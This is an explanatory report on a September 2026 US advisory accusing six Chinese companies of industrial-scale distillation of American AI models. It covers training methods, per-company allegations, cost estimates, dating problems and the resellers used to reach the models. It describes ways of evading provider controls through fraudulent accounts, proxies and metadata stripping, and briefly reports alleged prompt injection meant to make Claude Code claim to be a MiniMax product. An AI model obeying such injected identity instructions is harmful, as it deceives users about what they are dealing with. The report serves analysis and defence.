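# The Distillation Tactics Described in the September 2026 NSA, FBI and CISA Advisory

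## What the advisory is and how distillation works

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely use it to turn their own large, expensive models into small, cheap ones. It also works on a competitor's model, because anyone who can put questions to a model can keep the answers and train on them. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies are the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI); the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and guards the government's most sensitive networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises civilian agencies and private industry.

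The accusation appeared in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (2026), a joint cybersecurity advisory. The agencies write that the six companies have drawn on versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". All four are families of frontier models, the most capable AI models available at a given time. The agencies also claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

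### Form and standing of the advisory

A joint cybersecurity advisory is a public warning that several agencies sign together. Most describe a hacking group or a software weakness, the methods defenders should expect, and the countermeasures the agencies recommend. Edwards (2026), in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, mentions earlier ones from the same three agencies on Russian state-backed hackers and the BlackMatter ransomware. A more recent example is FBI, CISA and NSA's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), which came out a month after the distillation advisory. Its opening summary lists software vulnerabilities by number and includes a few key actions, a downloadable file of technical traces the intruders leave behind, and the intended readers. Agencies from six other countries also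 signed it. Only the three American agencies signed the distillation advisory, although they call for a response that includes "allied nations".

The distillation advisory departs from the usual pattern because it does not concern a software flaw. According to the agencies, the companies gained access to the models, often by devious means, and then asked them questions. The attribution section, which follows the executive summary, therefore lists the US models that each company allegedly used and the skills it sought. The rest of the document, as Edwards describes it, explains distillation, lists signs that someone is distilling a provider's model, catalogues the companies' techniques and recommends mitigations, with references to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

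The advice is mainly for companies that build and serve AI models, and to a lesser degree for the cloud platforms and resellers that pass requests to them. WaterISAC (2026), which passes security warnings to American water utilities, gives the advisory's number as AA26-251A in a notice of 10 September and tells its members that the mitigations are not really meant for them. The NSA addressed a broader public in its announcement, which Intelligence Community News carried in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. The NSA says better Chinese models strengthen military and hacking capabilities that China could use against the United States and its allies.

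The advisory is not binding and imposes no penalty on the six accused companies. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but this advisory is aimed at private AI companies, which may follow or ignore it. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, could only "strongly urge" them to act, in a statement quoted by MeriTalk. The agencies ask US AI companies to take three immediate steps: detect suspicious prompts, accounts and usage patterns; subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers; and share intelligence across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which are services that offer many providers' models through one interface.

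The agencies catalogued the techniques using MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, built ATLAS because older security frameworks did not fully cover attacks on AI. ATLAS groups attackers' methods by the goal they serve, such as gaining access or stealing data. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets the choice of ATLAS as a sign that the government wants the industry to treat distillation as the work of an adversary, with stages from preparation to exfiltration, rather than as a business dispute. That seems right. An ATLAS label gives defenders in different companies a common name for a method, but it is not evidence that a given company used that method.

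The agencies present four techniques as novel, meaning only that ATLAS had no entry for them. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* names them. "Premium subscription tier exploitation" is the sharing of flat-rate subscriptions among many users. "Centralized request routing infrastructure" is a centrally controlled hub that sends requests to many models and providers. "Automated request metadata sanitization" is the use of software to remove attached information that could identify a request's sender, such as an account or network address. "Systematic quota and cost optimization" means choosing, for each request, the route with the best price or the most allowance left. Many ordinary software firms also route requests among several AI providers and look for the cheapest capacity.

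The advisory followed almost seven months of public accusations. OpenAI made its accusations on 12 February 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts. Google reported similar attempts on Gemini the same month. On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum known as NSTM-4 (CNAS expands the abbreviation as National Security and Technology Memorandum, SecureWorld as National Science and Technology Memorandum).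 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes the memorandum's central finding that foreign entities, mostly in China, run "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that in the memorandum Michael Kratsios, the office's head, promised to warn US companies of the threat, let them coordinate against it, develop best practices with them and look for ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. The September advisory supplies the warning and a set of recommended practices. SecureWorld therefore treats NSTM-4 as the statement of policy and the advisory as its technical companion.

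### How distillation works

The model whose outputs are used is usually called the teacher, and the model that trains on them is called the student. In Senate testimony in April 2026, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) explained that researchers first developed the method to transfer knowledge from a large model to a smaller one. Many descriptions still define the student as the smaller of the two. In the present dispute, the teacher has to do something better than the student, but it doesn't have to be larger. DeepSeek-V3, one of the alleged students, has 671 billion parameters.

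A distillation project has four steps, and a developer usually goes round them several times.

1. **Choosing prompts.** The developer decides which skill the student lacks and assembles prompts that call for it: bugs to fix, contracts to interpret, problems in mathematics. In DeepSeek's case the NSA, CISA and FBI list legal work, creative and occupational writing, question answering and "agentic functions", meaning tasks in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools.

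2. **Collecting responses.** A program sends each prompt to the teacher and stores the response beside it. One request together with its response is an exchange. The program normally works through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which software, as opposed to a person at a chat window, uses a model. Providers bill API use by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost $15,000.

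3. **Filtering.** Some responses are wrong, repetitive or refusals, and a student that trains on them will reproduce the faults. For code, the developer can run tests and keep only programs that pass. For mathematics, a comparison with the known result will do. Where no such check exists, a second model can rate the responses. A developer who suspects that the provider has deliberately spoiled some answers has to catch them at this stage.

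4. **Training the student.** The developer then adjusts the student's internal numbers, its weights, so that it becomes more likely to give the teacher's responses to those prompts. Further training on example prompts and responses goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Afterwards the developer tests the student, finds where it still fails and chooses new prompts accordingly.

The fourth step is the same as ordinary SFT on text by human writers, with the teacher in the writer's place. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the teacher's response, and p for the student's probabilities. The quantity that training makes smaller, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's tokens:

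loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

The vertical bar means "given", so the student predicts each token from the prompt and the teacher's tokens up to that point. Suppose the prompt asks why 91 is not a prime number, and the teacher's response is "divisible by seven", with each word counting as one token. Before training, the student gives "divisible" a probability of 0.5, "by" a probability of 0.8 after "divisible", and "seven" a probability of 0.25 after "divisible by". With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30. The three probabilities multiply to 0.1, so the student would have produced this response 10% of the time. Training shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probabilities rise to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 1.02 and the student gives the teacher's response 36% of the time. Over hundreds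 of thousands of examples, the student learns what the responses have in common, such as a way of breaking up problems or a habit of checking results, and applies it to prompts outside the collection. How well it does so depends a good deal on how capable it was before training.

Whoever has the teacher's full probabilities can do better than this. In the example the teacher may have given "seven" a probability of 0.7 and "thirteen" 0.3, because 91 is 7 × 13 and either answer is right. The text shows only "seven". A developer who sees both numbers can use a loss that weights each possible token by the teacher's probability q for it:

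loss at one position = −Σ q(token) × log p(token)

If the student starts with 0.25 on "seven" and 0.05 on "thirteen", this comes to 0.7 × 1.39 + 0.3 × 3.00 = 1.87. Training on the teacher's probabilities raises the student's probability for both right answers, while training on the text alone raises "seven" and lowers everything else, including "thirteen", a mistake that only many further examples can correct. Full probabilities therefore carry much more information per token, and a provider that distills its own model already has them.

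An outsider rarely sees the teacher model's full set of probabilities for each token. Most of what an API returns is text. Some providers have also offered the probabilities of a handful of top candidates at each position, out of a vocabulary that may run to 100,000 tokens or more. Asking the same question many times gives a rough estimate of the rest, at many times the price. Teacher and student also often split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities do not line up. The exception to this limited access is a model whose weights anyone can download. The agencies list one such model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, among those Moonshot AI used, and a developer who runs it on private machines can read every probability. For Claude, Gemini and the closed versions of GPT, distillation from outside means training on large amounts of text. The teacher's weights stay on the provider's servers,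 and the outsider gets only a sample of the model's behaviour.

An outsider gets only the model's text, so the kind of text makes a large difference. A final answer alone doesn't show the student how to reach it. A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, does, so providers often hide or summarise it.

A teacher can do more than write example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scores can come from another company's model. Suppose the student writes four solutions to a problem and the teacher grades them 9, 6, 5 and 4 out of 10, an average of 6. In one common scheme, training then raises the probability of the first solution in proportion to its 3-point lead over the average, leaves the second alone, and lowers the probability of the other two in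 proportion to their shortfall. The student thus picks up the teacher's judgement of what makes a good solution from the scores alone, without any text from the teacher. Teachers can also invent practice problems, write the tests that check a program, or clean up training text from other sources.

The agencies list supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) alongside software engineering and mathematics among the things that Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba "distilled". This is odd because SFT and RL are training methods, not something a model outputs as it does code. The advisory probably means that the companies used the American models' outputs as examples for SFT and as scores or practice tasks for RL, but the attribution section does not specify which of these uses occurred. The difference matters to a provider looking for distillers because requests for grades look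 quite different from requests for long worked solutions.

### Where the agencies draw the line

A provider that shrinks its own model and a rival that copies it may run the same code on the same sort of data, and nothing in the loss function distinguishes the permitted use from the forbidden one. The NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge at the outset that distillation is a "legitimate and useful technique in AI research". They condemn "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation on an industrial scale that extracts "restricted proprietary functionalities and capabilities", but they give no checklist for identifying it. Malice has to be inferred from the conduct they describe: breaking providers' terms of use, getting around the bar on customers in certain countries, concealing who is making the requests, and spreading requests over many accounts and services so that no single provider sees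 them all.

Other American statements emphasize different features of improper distillation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading US developers, focuses on permission in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which contrasts authorized with adversarial distillation. CISA's announcement focuses on purpose, describing companies as misusing the technique when they try to acquire a competitor's capabilities faster and more cheaply than by developing them legitimately. Kratsios treated scale and secrecy as what makes distillation objectionable. In a July 2026 post quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he objected to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" but praised legitimate distillation for its part in open innovation.

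The central case, a company that runs millions of requests through false accounts to build a rival product, meets all of these criteria, but other cases meet only some. A university group that trains a small model on a few thousand answers from GPT may be breaking OpenAI's terms, but it hides nothing and threatens nobody's business. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that companies and open-source groups commonly distill other AI systems as part of legitimate work. A large corporate customer with full permission may send as many requests as any distiller, which is why eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that volume alone does not establish malice. Lack of permission seems to matter most. Concealment matters mainly as a sign that a company knew it had no permission, and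 scale determines how much harm follows.

Some of the listed items don't fit the agencies' own definition well. One is GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and use under a permissive licence, so there is no need to use false accounts or get around regional blocks to train on its outputs. The agencies also write that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. That may well have broken Anthropic's rules on who can be a customer, but it is distillation only if the output is used to train a model. These items are few compared with the closed models listed, but they show that the attribution section covers more than the malicious distillation described in the executive summary.

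China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet, the ministry called distillation a widely used and neutral technique and said the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds. The US agencies describe the technique in much the same way. The two governments disagree about how the models were accessed and whether breaching a provider's terms amounts to anything more serious. The second question is a matter of contract and intellectual-property law, which a cybersecurity advisory cannot settle.

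## How much was taken, by whom and from which models

The NSA, CISA and FBI say the six companies have taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. Their executive summary does not break this total down by company or provider, or explain how the agencies reached it. "Billions" could mean anything from a modest experiment to a very large operation. The entries for the individual companies are more informative.

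### The allegations by company

For each company, the agencies give a period, the American models it allegedly used and the skills it wanted from them. The table uses the agencies' names for the models, including some odd ones. The skill in the Z.AI row comes from SecureWorld's account of the advisory.

| Company | Period | US models allegedly used | Skills sought | Chinese models said to have benefited |
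|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, 2.5 Flash Preview; GPT-4, 4o, 4 Mini, 4 Nano, 5; Grok 4 | Legal work, tasks governed by API rules, writing with chain-of-thought drafts, agentic functions, question answering, coaching, "functional creation", SFT, creative and occupational writing | V3, R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 Thinking, Fable 5; GPT-oss-20b, GPT-3, 4o, 4o mini, 5, 5 Codex, 5 Pro; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Image, 2.5 Pro, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | SFT, RL, software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2 (from GPT-4o), Kimi K3 (from Fable 5) |
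| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation, combining RL, SFT and distillation | Qwen family |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | Chain-of-thought reasoning, RL, SFT, software engineering | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5; GPT-5 Mini, 5 Pro, 5.1, 5.1 Codex, 5.2 | Coding, agentic functions | Step 4 |
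| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain-of-thought reasoning | None named |

Claude appears in all six entries, GPT in five, Gemini in three and Grok in two. Claude's popularity fits the skills sought, since five of the six companies wanted help with coding or agentic work. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert judges in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic work when Anthropic made its accusations in February 2026. He expects such a lead to last only months. Mathematics was once a speciality too, but developers can now get good worked solutions from many models.

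Some entries are much more precise than others. StepFun's lists nine exact versions. Alibaba's lists "Claude-4", "Claude Opus" and "Claude Sonnet", which overlap because Claude 4 includes both an Opus and a Sonnet. MiniMax's includes Claude Code, which is a tool, not a model.

The agencies also make the unusual allegation that MiniMax used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code identify as a MiniMax product. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the material a model reads so that it follows them instead of its real ones. The agencies give no motive, but MiniMax may have wanted to avoid having to clean its training data. A model trained on Claude's output tends to introduce itself as Claude, which is embarrassing in a rival product, and MiniMax wouldn't need to remove those references if Claude already answered as MiniMax.

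The attribution section gives a volume only for Z.AI, which CyberInsider and SecureWorld both report as billions of tokens from the two models in the table. The agencies also use "billions" for all six companies together, so it is unlikely to be a careful estimate for either Z.AI or the group.

The advisory's attribution section describes the data Moonshot AI took from Fable 5 only as "significant", but press accounts of the whole advisory are more specific. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reports millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT, and CyberScoop reports millions of queries targeting agentic reasoning, coding and data analysis, and computer vision. Anthropic listed the same targets in February when it described what Moonshot had wanted from Claude, so the agencies probably took some or all of their figure from Anthropic. If so, their figure does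 not independently confirm Anthropic's.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers, which cover only Claude. In February 2026, it reported that MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. These figures add up to 16.55 million exchanges, of which MiniMax accounts for 78.5%, Moonshot 20.5% and DeepSeek 0.9%.

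Anthropic's post and the agencies' advisory both put DeepSeek first, and the agencies give it the longest list of skills, but MiniMax sent about 87 times as many requests to Claude. Lambert thinks Anthropic led with DeepSeek because it is the best known, and that its 150,000 exchanges are too few to make any real difference to its next large model. Lambert suspects they came from a small team whose work was unknown to most of the company, but this is a guess and concerns only Claude. The agencies also list eight OpenAI, Google and xAI models for DeepSeek, and none of those providers has published a comparable count for it. Lawfare reported that Google has described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, which is about the size of DeepSeek's traffic to Claude.

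Counting exchanges exaggerates the gap between MiniMax and DeepSeek. MiniMax wanted agentic coding, where each step of a task, such as reading a file, editing it or running a test, is a separate exchange. If a typical task took 20 steps, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 650,000 tasks. DeepSeek wanted, among other things, worked reasoning and grades for finished answers, each of which can come from a single exchange. Counted by task, the ratio of MiniMax's total to DeepSeek's would be closer to 4 to 1 than 87 to 1.

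Anthropic's post gives no start or end date for any of the three campaigns and does not name the versions of Claude involved, so readers can't match its counts to the periods and models in the agencies' lists. Anthropic also says that the resellers carrying the campaigns' traffic mixed it with requests from unrelated customers, but it doesn't explain how it told the two apart, so the counts could be too high or too low.

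Anthropic made a larger accusation in June, in a letter to two US senators. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Freifeld (2026) reported the accusation for Reuters in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. The traffic averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day over the 45 days, but only about 26 a day per account, which a programmer using an agentic tool can easily send in a morning.

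The Alibaba campaign brings the total for Claude, including the February figures, to more than 45 million exchanges. Alibaba accounts for 64% of these, MiniMax for 29%, Moonshot for 7% and DeepSeek for 0.3%.

The agencies' entry for Alibaba dates the company's distillation to late 2025 and omits a later campaign, the largest in Anthropic's accounts. The agencies almost certainly knew about it, because Reuters had reported it eleven weeks before the advisory came out, and The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic told White House officials as well as senators. The agencies may have drawn up their company entries from older material and updated only some of them, since the entries for Moonshot and Z.AI run into mid-2026. The attribution section is therefore not a complete list of what American companies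 have alleged.

### Tokens and cost

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies give the length of a typical exchange, so the next table assumes 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per exchange, including prompt and response. That suits a question with a worked answer of a page or two. The prices for Claude Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, come from *GLM-5*, a Hugging Face article on a Z.AI model. The cost column applies the higher price to every token, so it is an upper limit for exchanges of this length.

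| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 1,000 to 2,000 an exchange | Cost at $25 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 to 26 billion | $325,000 to $650,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 to 6.8 billion | $85,000 to $170,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 150 to 300 million | $3,750 to $7,500 |
| Total for February | 16.55 million | 16.6 to 33.1 billion | $414,000 to $828,000 |
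| Alibaba (June letter) | 28.8 million | 28.8 to 57.6 billion | $720,000 to $1.44 million |

If half the tokens were input, the average price would drop to $15 per million and the February total to between $248,000 and $497,000.

Lambert assumes much longer exchanges, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, about ten times the estimate in the table. Much of the difference comes from whether repeated text is counted each time it is sent. In agentic work, the software usually sends the model the whole history of the task with every new request, because the model keeps no memory between requests. Suppose a task has 20 exchanges, each adding 1,000 tokens of input and output. The first exchange involves 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 20,000. The provider processes and bills 210,000 tokens, or 10,500 an exchange, which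 is within Lambert's range. But the finished record contains only 20,000 tokens, or 1,000 an exchange. The two estimates can therefore both be right about the same traffic. Lambert's better reflects how much the provider's computers had to process, while the lower one better reflects how much text the distiller ended up with.

The same example gives a more realistic cost. Of the 210,000 tokens, the model read 200,000 for $1.00 and wrote 10,000 for $0.25. At $1.25 for 20 exchanges, the 16.4 million exchanges of MiniMax and Moonshot would cost about $1 million, before the discounts providers give for reading the same text again. The bill would reach $10 million with the longest exchanges Lambert allows for and every token charged at the output price.

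These figures are list-price values, not the amounts the companies paid. They are calculated with the price of Opus 4.6, though some of the Claude versions the companies used were probably cheaper. As Lambert points out, Anthropic did not disclose whether the traffic came through the API, the chat application or Claude Code, and monthly subscribers don't pay by the token. SecureWorld reports that the resellers described in the advisory charge a fraction of the official price. Even the list price would hardly deter a company that trains large models. The main obstacle for these buyers is that Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China.

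Whether this is a lot of data depends on the stage of training. DeepSeek trained the first V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of general text, and 33 billion is about 0.2% of that. The later stages, which turn a model that continues text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks, need far less. According to Lambert, who helped build the open American model Olmo 3, its supervised fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens. On the low estimate, the February exchanges would be enough for a dataset of about that size. Lambert thinks the MiniMax and Moonshot volumes could meaningfully improve a model in these later stages, but does not think they were crucial to the two companies' abilities in this part of training.

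The number of tokens taken is a crude measure of how much a distiller gains. A distiller who asks Claude to clean up existing training text uses many tokens to get a few good ones, and one who asks for grades may keep only a number. Lambert writes that researchers have also found that output from a good teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. A company could gain much more from one billion tokens on a skill its model lacked than from 30 billion others.

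### Whether the dates fit

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. The release dates of three of those models contradict this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. DeepSeek could not have used them by mid-2025 without pre-release access, which the agencies do not allege.

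The dates are also a problem if V3 and R1 mean the original models, which DeepSeek released on 26 December 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most of the twelve American models did not exist by then.

| American models on the DeepSeek list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version that could realistically have used them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) |
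| Claude 3.7; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | February to April 2025 | Updated V3 (24 March 2025) for Claude 3.7; updated R1 (28 May 2025) for the Gemini previews |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | 22 May and 9 July 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August to September 2025 | V3.2 (1 December 2025) |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" because OpenAI never sold models under those names. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, which came out with GPT-4.1 mini. So two or three of the twelve models were available before the first V3.

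Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek kept using the V3 name for a year, and V3.2 appeared late enough for a developer to have trained it on output from every model in the list. The list is therefore possible, but only if the agencies meant the whole V3 family and the campaign lasted until autumn 2025 rather than ending in the middle of the year. The list is harder to reconcile with R1, whose May 2025 update came too early to have been trained on output from Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. It almost certainly came too early for Sonnet 4 as well, which Anthropic had released six days before. The agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which suggests that they meant the original version.

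The agencies most likely merged evidence from different months of 2025 under one heading and gave it the wrong end date. Such a drafting error would not make the underlying observations false, but it does limit what readers can learn from the list about the first V3 and R1, the models to which the disputed $5.6 million training cost applies. At most three models on the list could have been teachers for those two, all of them from OpenAI and none a reasoning model.

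The agencies do not list OpenAI's o1 for DeepSeek or for anyone else, which is as puzzling as the late dates. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes R1 as competitive in reasoning with o1, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI had offered o1 in preview since September 2024, so it was the obvious teacher for a company building a reasoning model that winter. Lambert recalls that, around the time of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting at hidden reasoning.

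The agencies have issued no known correction or explanation. SecureWorld repeated most of the DeepSeek list and CyberInsider repeated a shorter version, but neither commented on the dates.

MiniMax's entry has a similar but smaller problem. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, so Gemini 3 Pro can only have helped with a later update such as M2.1, released in December. "Gemini 1" is strange because it dates from December 2023 and was two generations old by late 2025, when there were far better models to distill from. StepFun's entry has no such problem, because every version in it was on sale by mid-December 2025.

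CyberScoop counted 18 items in Moonshot's list, but the list has fewer distinct models. "Nano Banana" is the popular name of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, so the agencies seem to have listed one image model twice, though they may have meant its successor, Nano Banana Pro. "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched on. Without these two repetitions, the list has 16 models. It also includes GPT-3, but OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 models from its API in January 2024, well before the stated start in mid-2025, so the agencies may mean GPT-3.5.

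GPT-oss-20b, the downloadable model in Moonshot's list, can run on a company's own machines, which leaves OpenAI no records to search for suspicious customers. The agencies must have learned of Moonshot's use in some other way, such as from a cloud service that hosted the model or from information about Moonshot's own systems. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Kratsios, of the White House science office, as writing in July that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for large-scale distillation. If the agencies' list came from a menu of models on that platform, that could explain why it includes an old model, a free one, a nickname and a separate "thinking" setting. The agencies have not described where the list came from, so this is conjecture. Such a menu would also show only that employees could choose a model, not that the company trained on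 its output.

Kratsios had already made the allegation about Fable 5 and Kimi K3 in July, two months before the September advisory, as Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reported. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected it at the time, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

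The alleged timeline is possible but tight. Freifeld reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic switched off access to them worldwide. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July. Access had returned by then, since Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) described Fable 5 that day as the most advanced model widely available. Moonshot therefore had to collect its Fable 5 data before 12 June or between the model's return and K3's release. Training a model of K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters by Moonshot's figure, normally takes months, so output from a model this recent probably went into the final stages, where a few billion well-chosen tokens can still improve particular skills. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, one of the alleged victims, doubted that distillation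 could explain K3's performance.

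## Access through resellers and shared subscriptions

Anthropic does not sell Claude in mainland China, and OpenAI's products are unavailable there too, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Okta, a company that makes login software, writes in a 2026 investigation of the trade in AI accounts that the Chinese government also bans or blocks some American models. An accused company that wanted a closed American model therefore needed a foreign subsidiary, a false identity or somebody else's account.

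On paper, Anthropic cut off overseas subsidiaries of companies from restricted regions on 4 September 2025. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic said such companies had kept using its services through these subsidiaries, and argued that Chinese law can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. According to Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab who investigated the gray market for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic now refuses any entity that companies based in an unsupported region own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly. This excludes, for example, a Dublin firm whose Singapore parent belongs to a Beijing company. The rule extends to overseas operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). In April 2026, Anthropic also began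 asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie.

Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries even after American developers tightened their controls, according to an April 2026 House Foreign Affairs Committee report summarized by ASIS, an association of security professionals. In July, Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure as one of those services. The American agencies accuse neither company of distillation, which suggests that large Chinese firms also go around the ban for reasons other than training on Claude's output.

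### The routes the agencies name

The NSA, CISA and FBI list four routes of access: the providers' own ("native") APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators and transfer stations. They differ mainly in whose account the provider sees and who else could identify the buyer.

| Route | Account the provider sees | Who else might know the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Native API | One that the buyer registered under false or borrowed details | Payment companies |
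| Cloud platform | A customer of the cloud company | The cloud company, which handles registration and billing |
| Aggregator | The aggregator's own | The aggregator |
| Transfer station | One of many that the reseller controls | Often nobody but the reseller |

A barred company can use a developer's native API only through a fraudulent account, registered with details that hide the real customer. SecureWorld reports that the agencies looked for groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details. Cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Google's also sell access to Claude, so a buyer can use it without registering with Anthropic.

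Aggregators and transfer stations both take a customer's request, pass it to a model and return the answer. According to Qian, the legitimate aggregators charge standard rates under open agreements with the providers, while transfer stations exist to get around restrictions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction more precisely, calling a service a "shadow API" if it sells a closed model in regions where the provider does not, uses the reseller's own credentials and does not publish the route that requests take. The agencies blur this distinction somewhat when they write that aggregators "automatically obfuscate user metadata", because an aggregator that sends every request from its own account hides the customer from the provider even if no one is trying to hide.

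MITRE's catalogue already covers transfer stations under *AI Service Proxies*. The entry defines these proxies as commercial services that resell access to AI models and notes that their mixed traffic can make abuse hard to detect. It mentions hacking and phishing as uses besides distillation.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the best-known example, a single proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. If these were all among the roughly 24,000 accounts in the DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns, one middleman supplied more than four-fifths of them, which suggests that the three campaigns bought access in the same market rather than each obtaining it independently. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, Just Security reports. The agencies cite such industry disclosures as evidence that no single provider can see a whole campaign,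 according to SecureWorld.

### Who sells access

A transfer station is a server outside China that forwards customers' requests so that they appear to come from its own location. Customers pay in Chinese currency (RMB) through an app such as Alipay or WeChat, and do not need a foreign bank card or a connection that bypasses China's internet controls.

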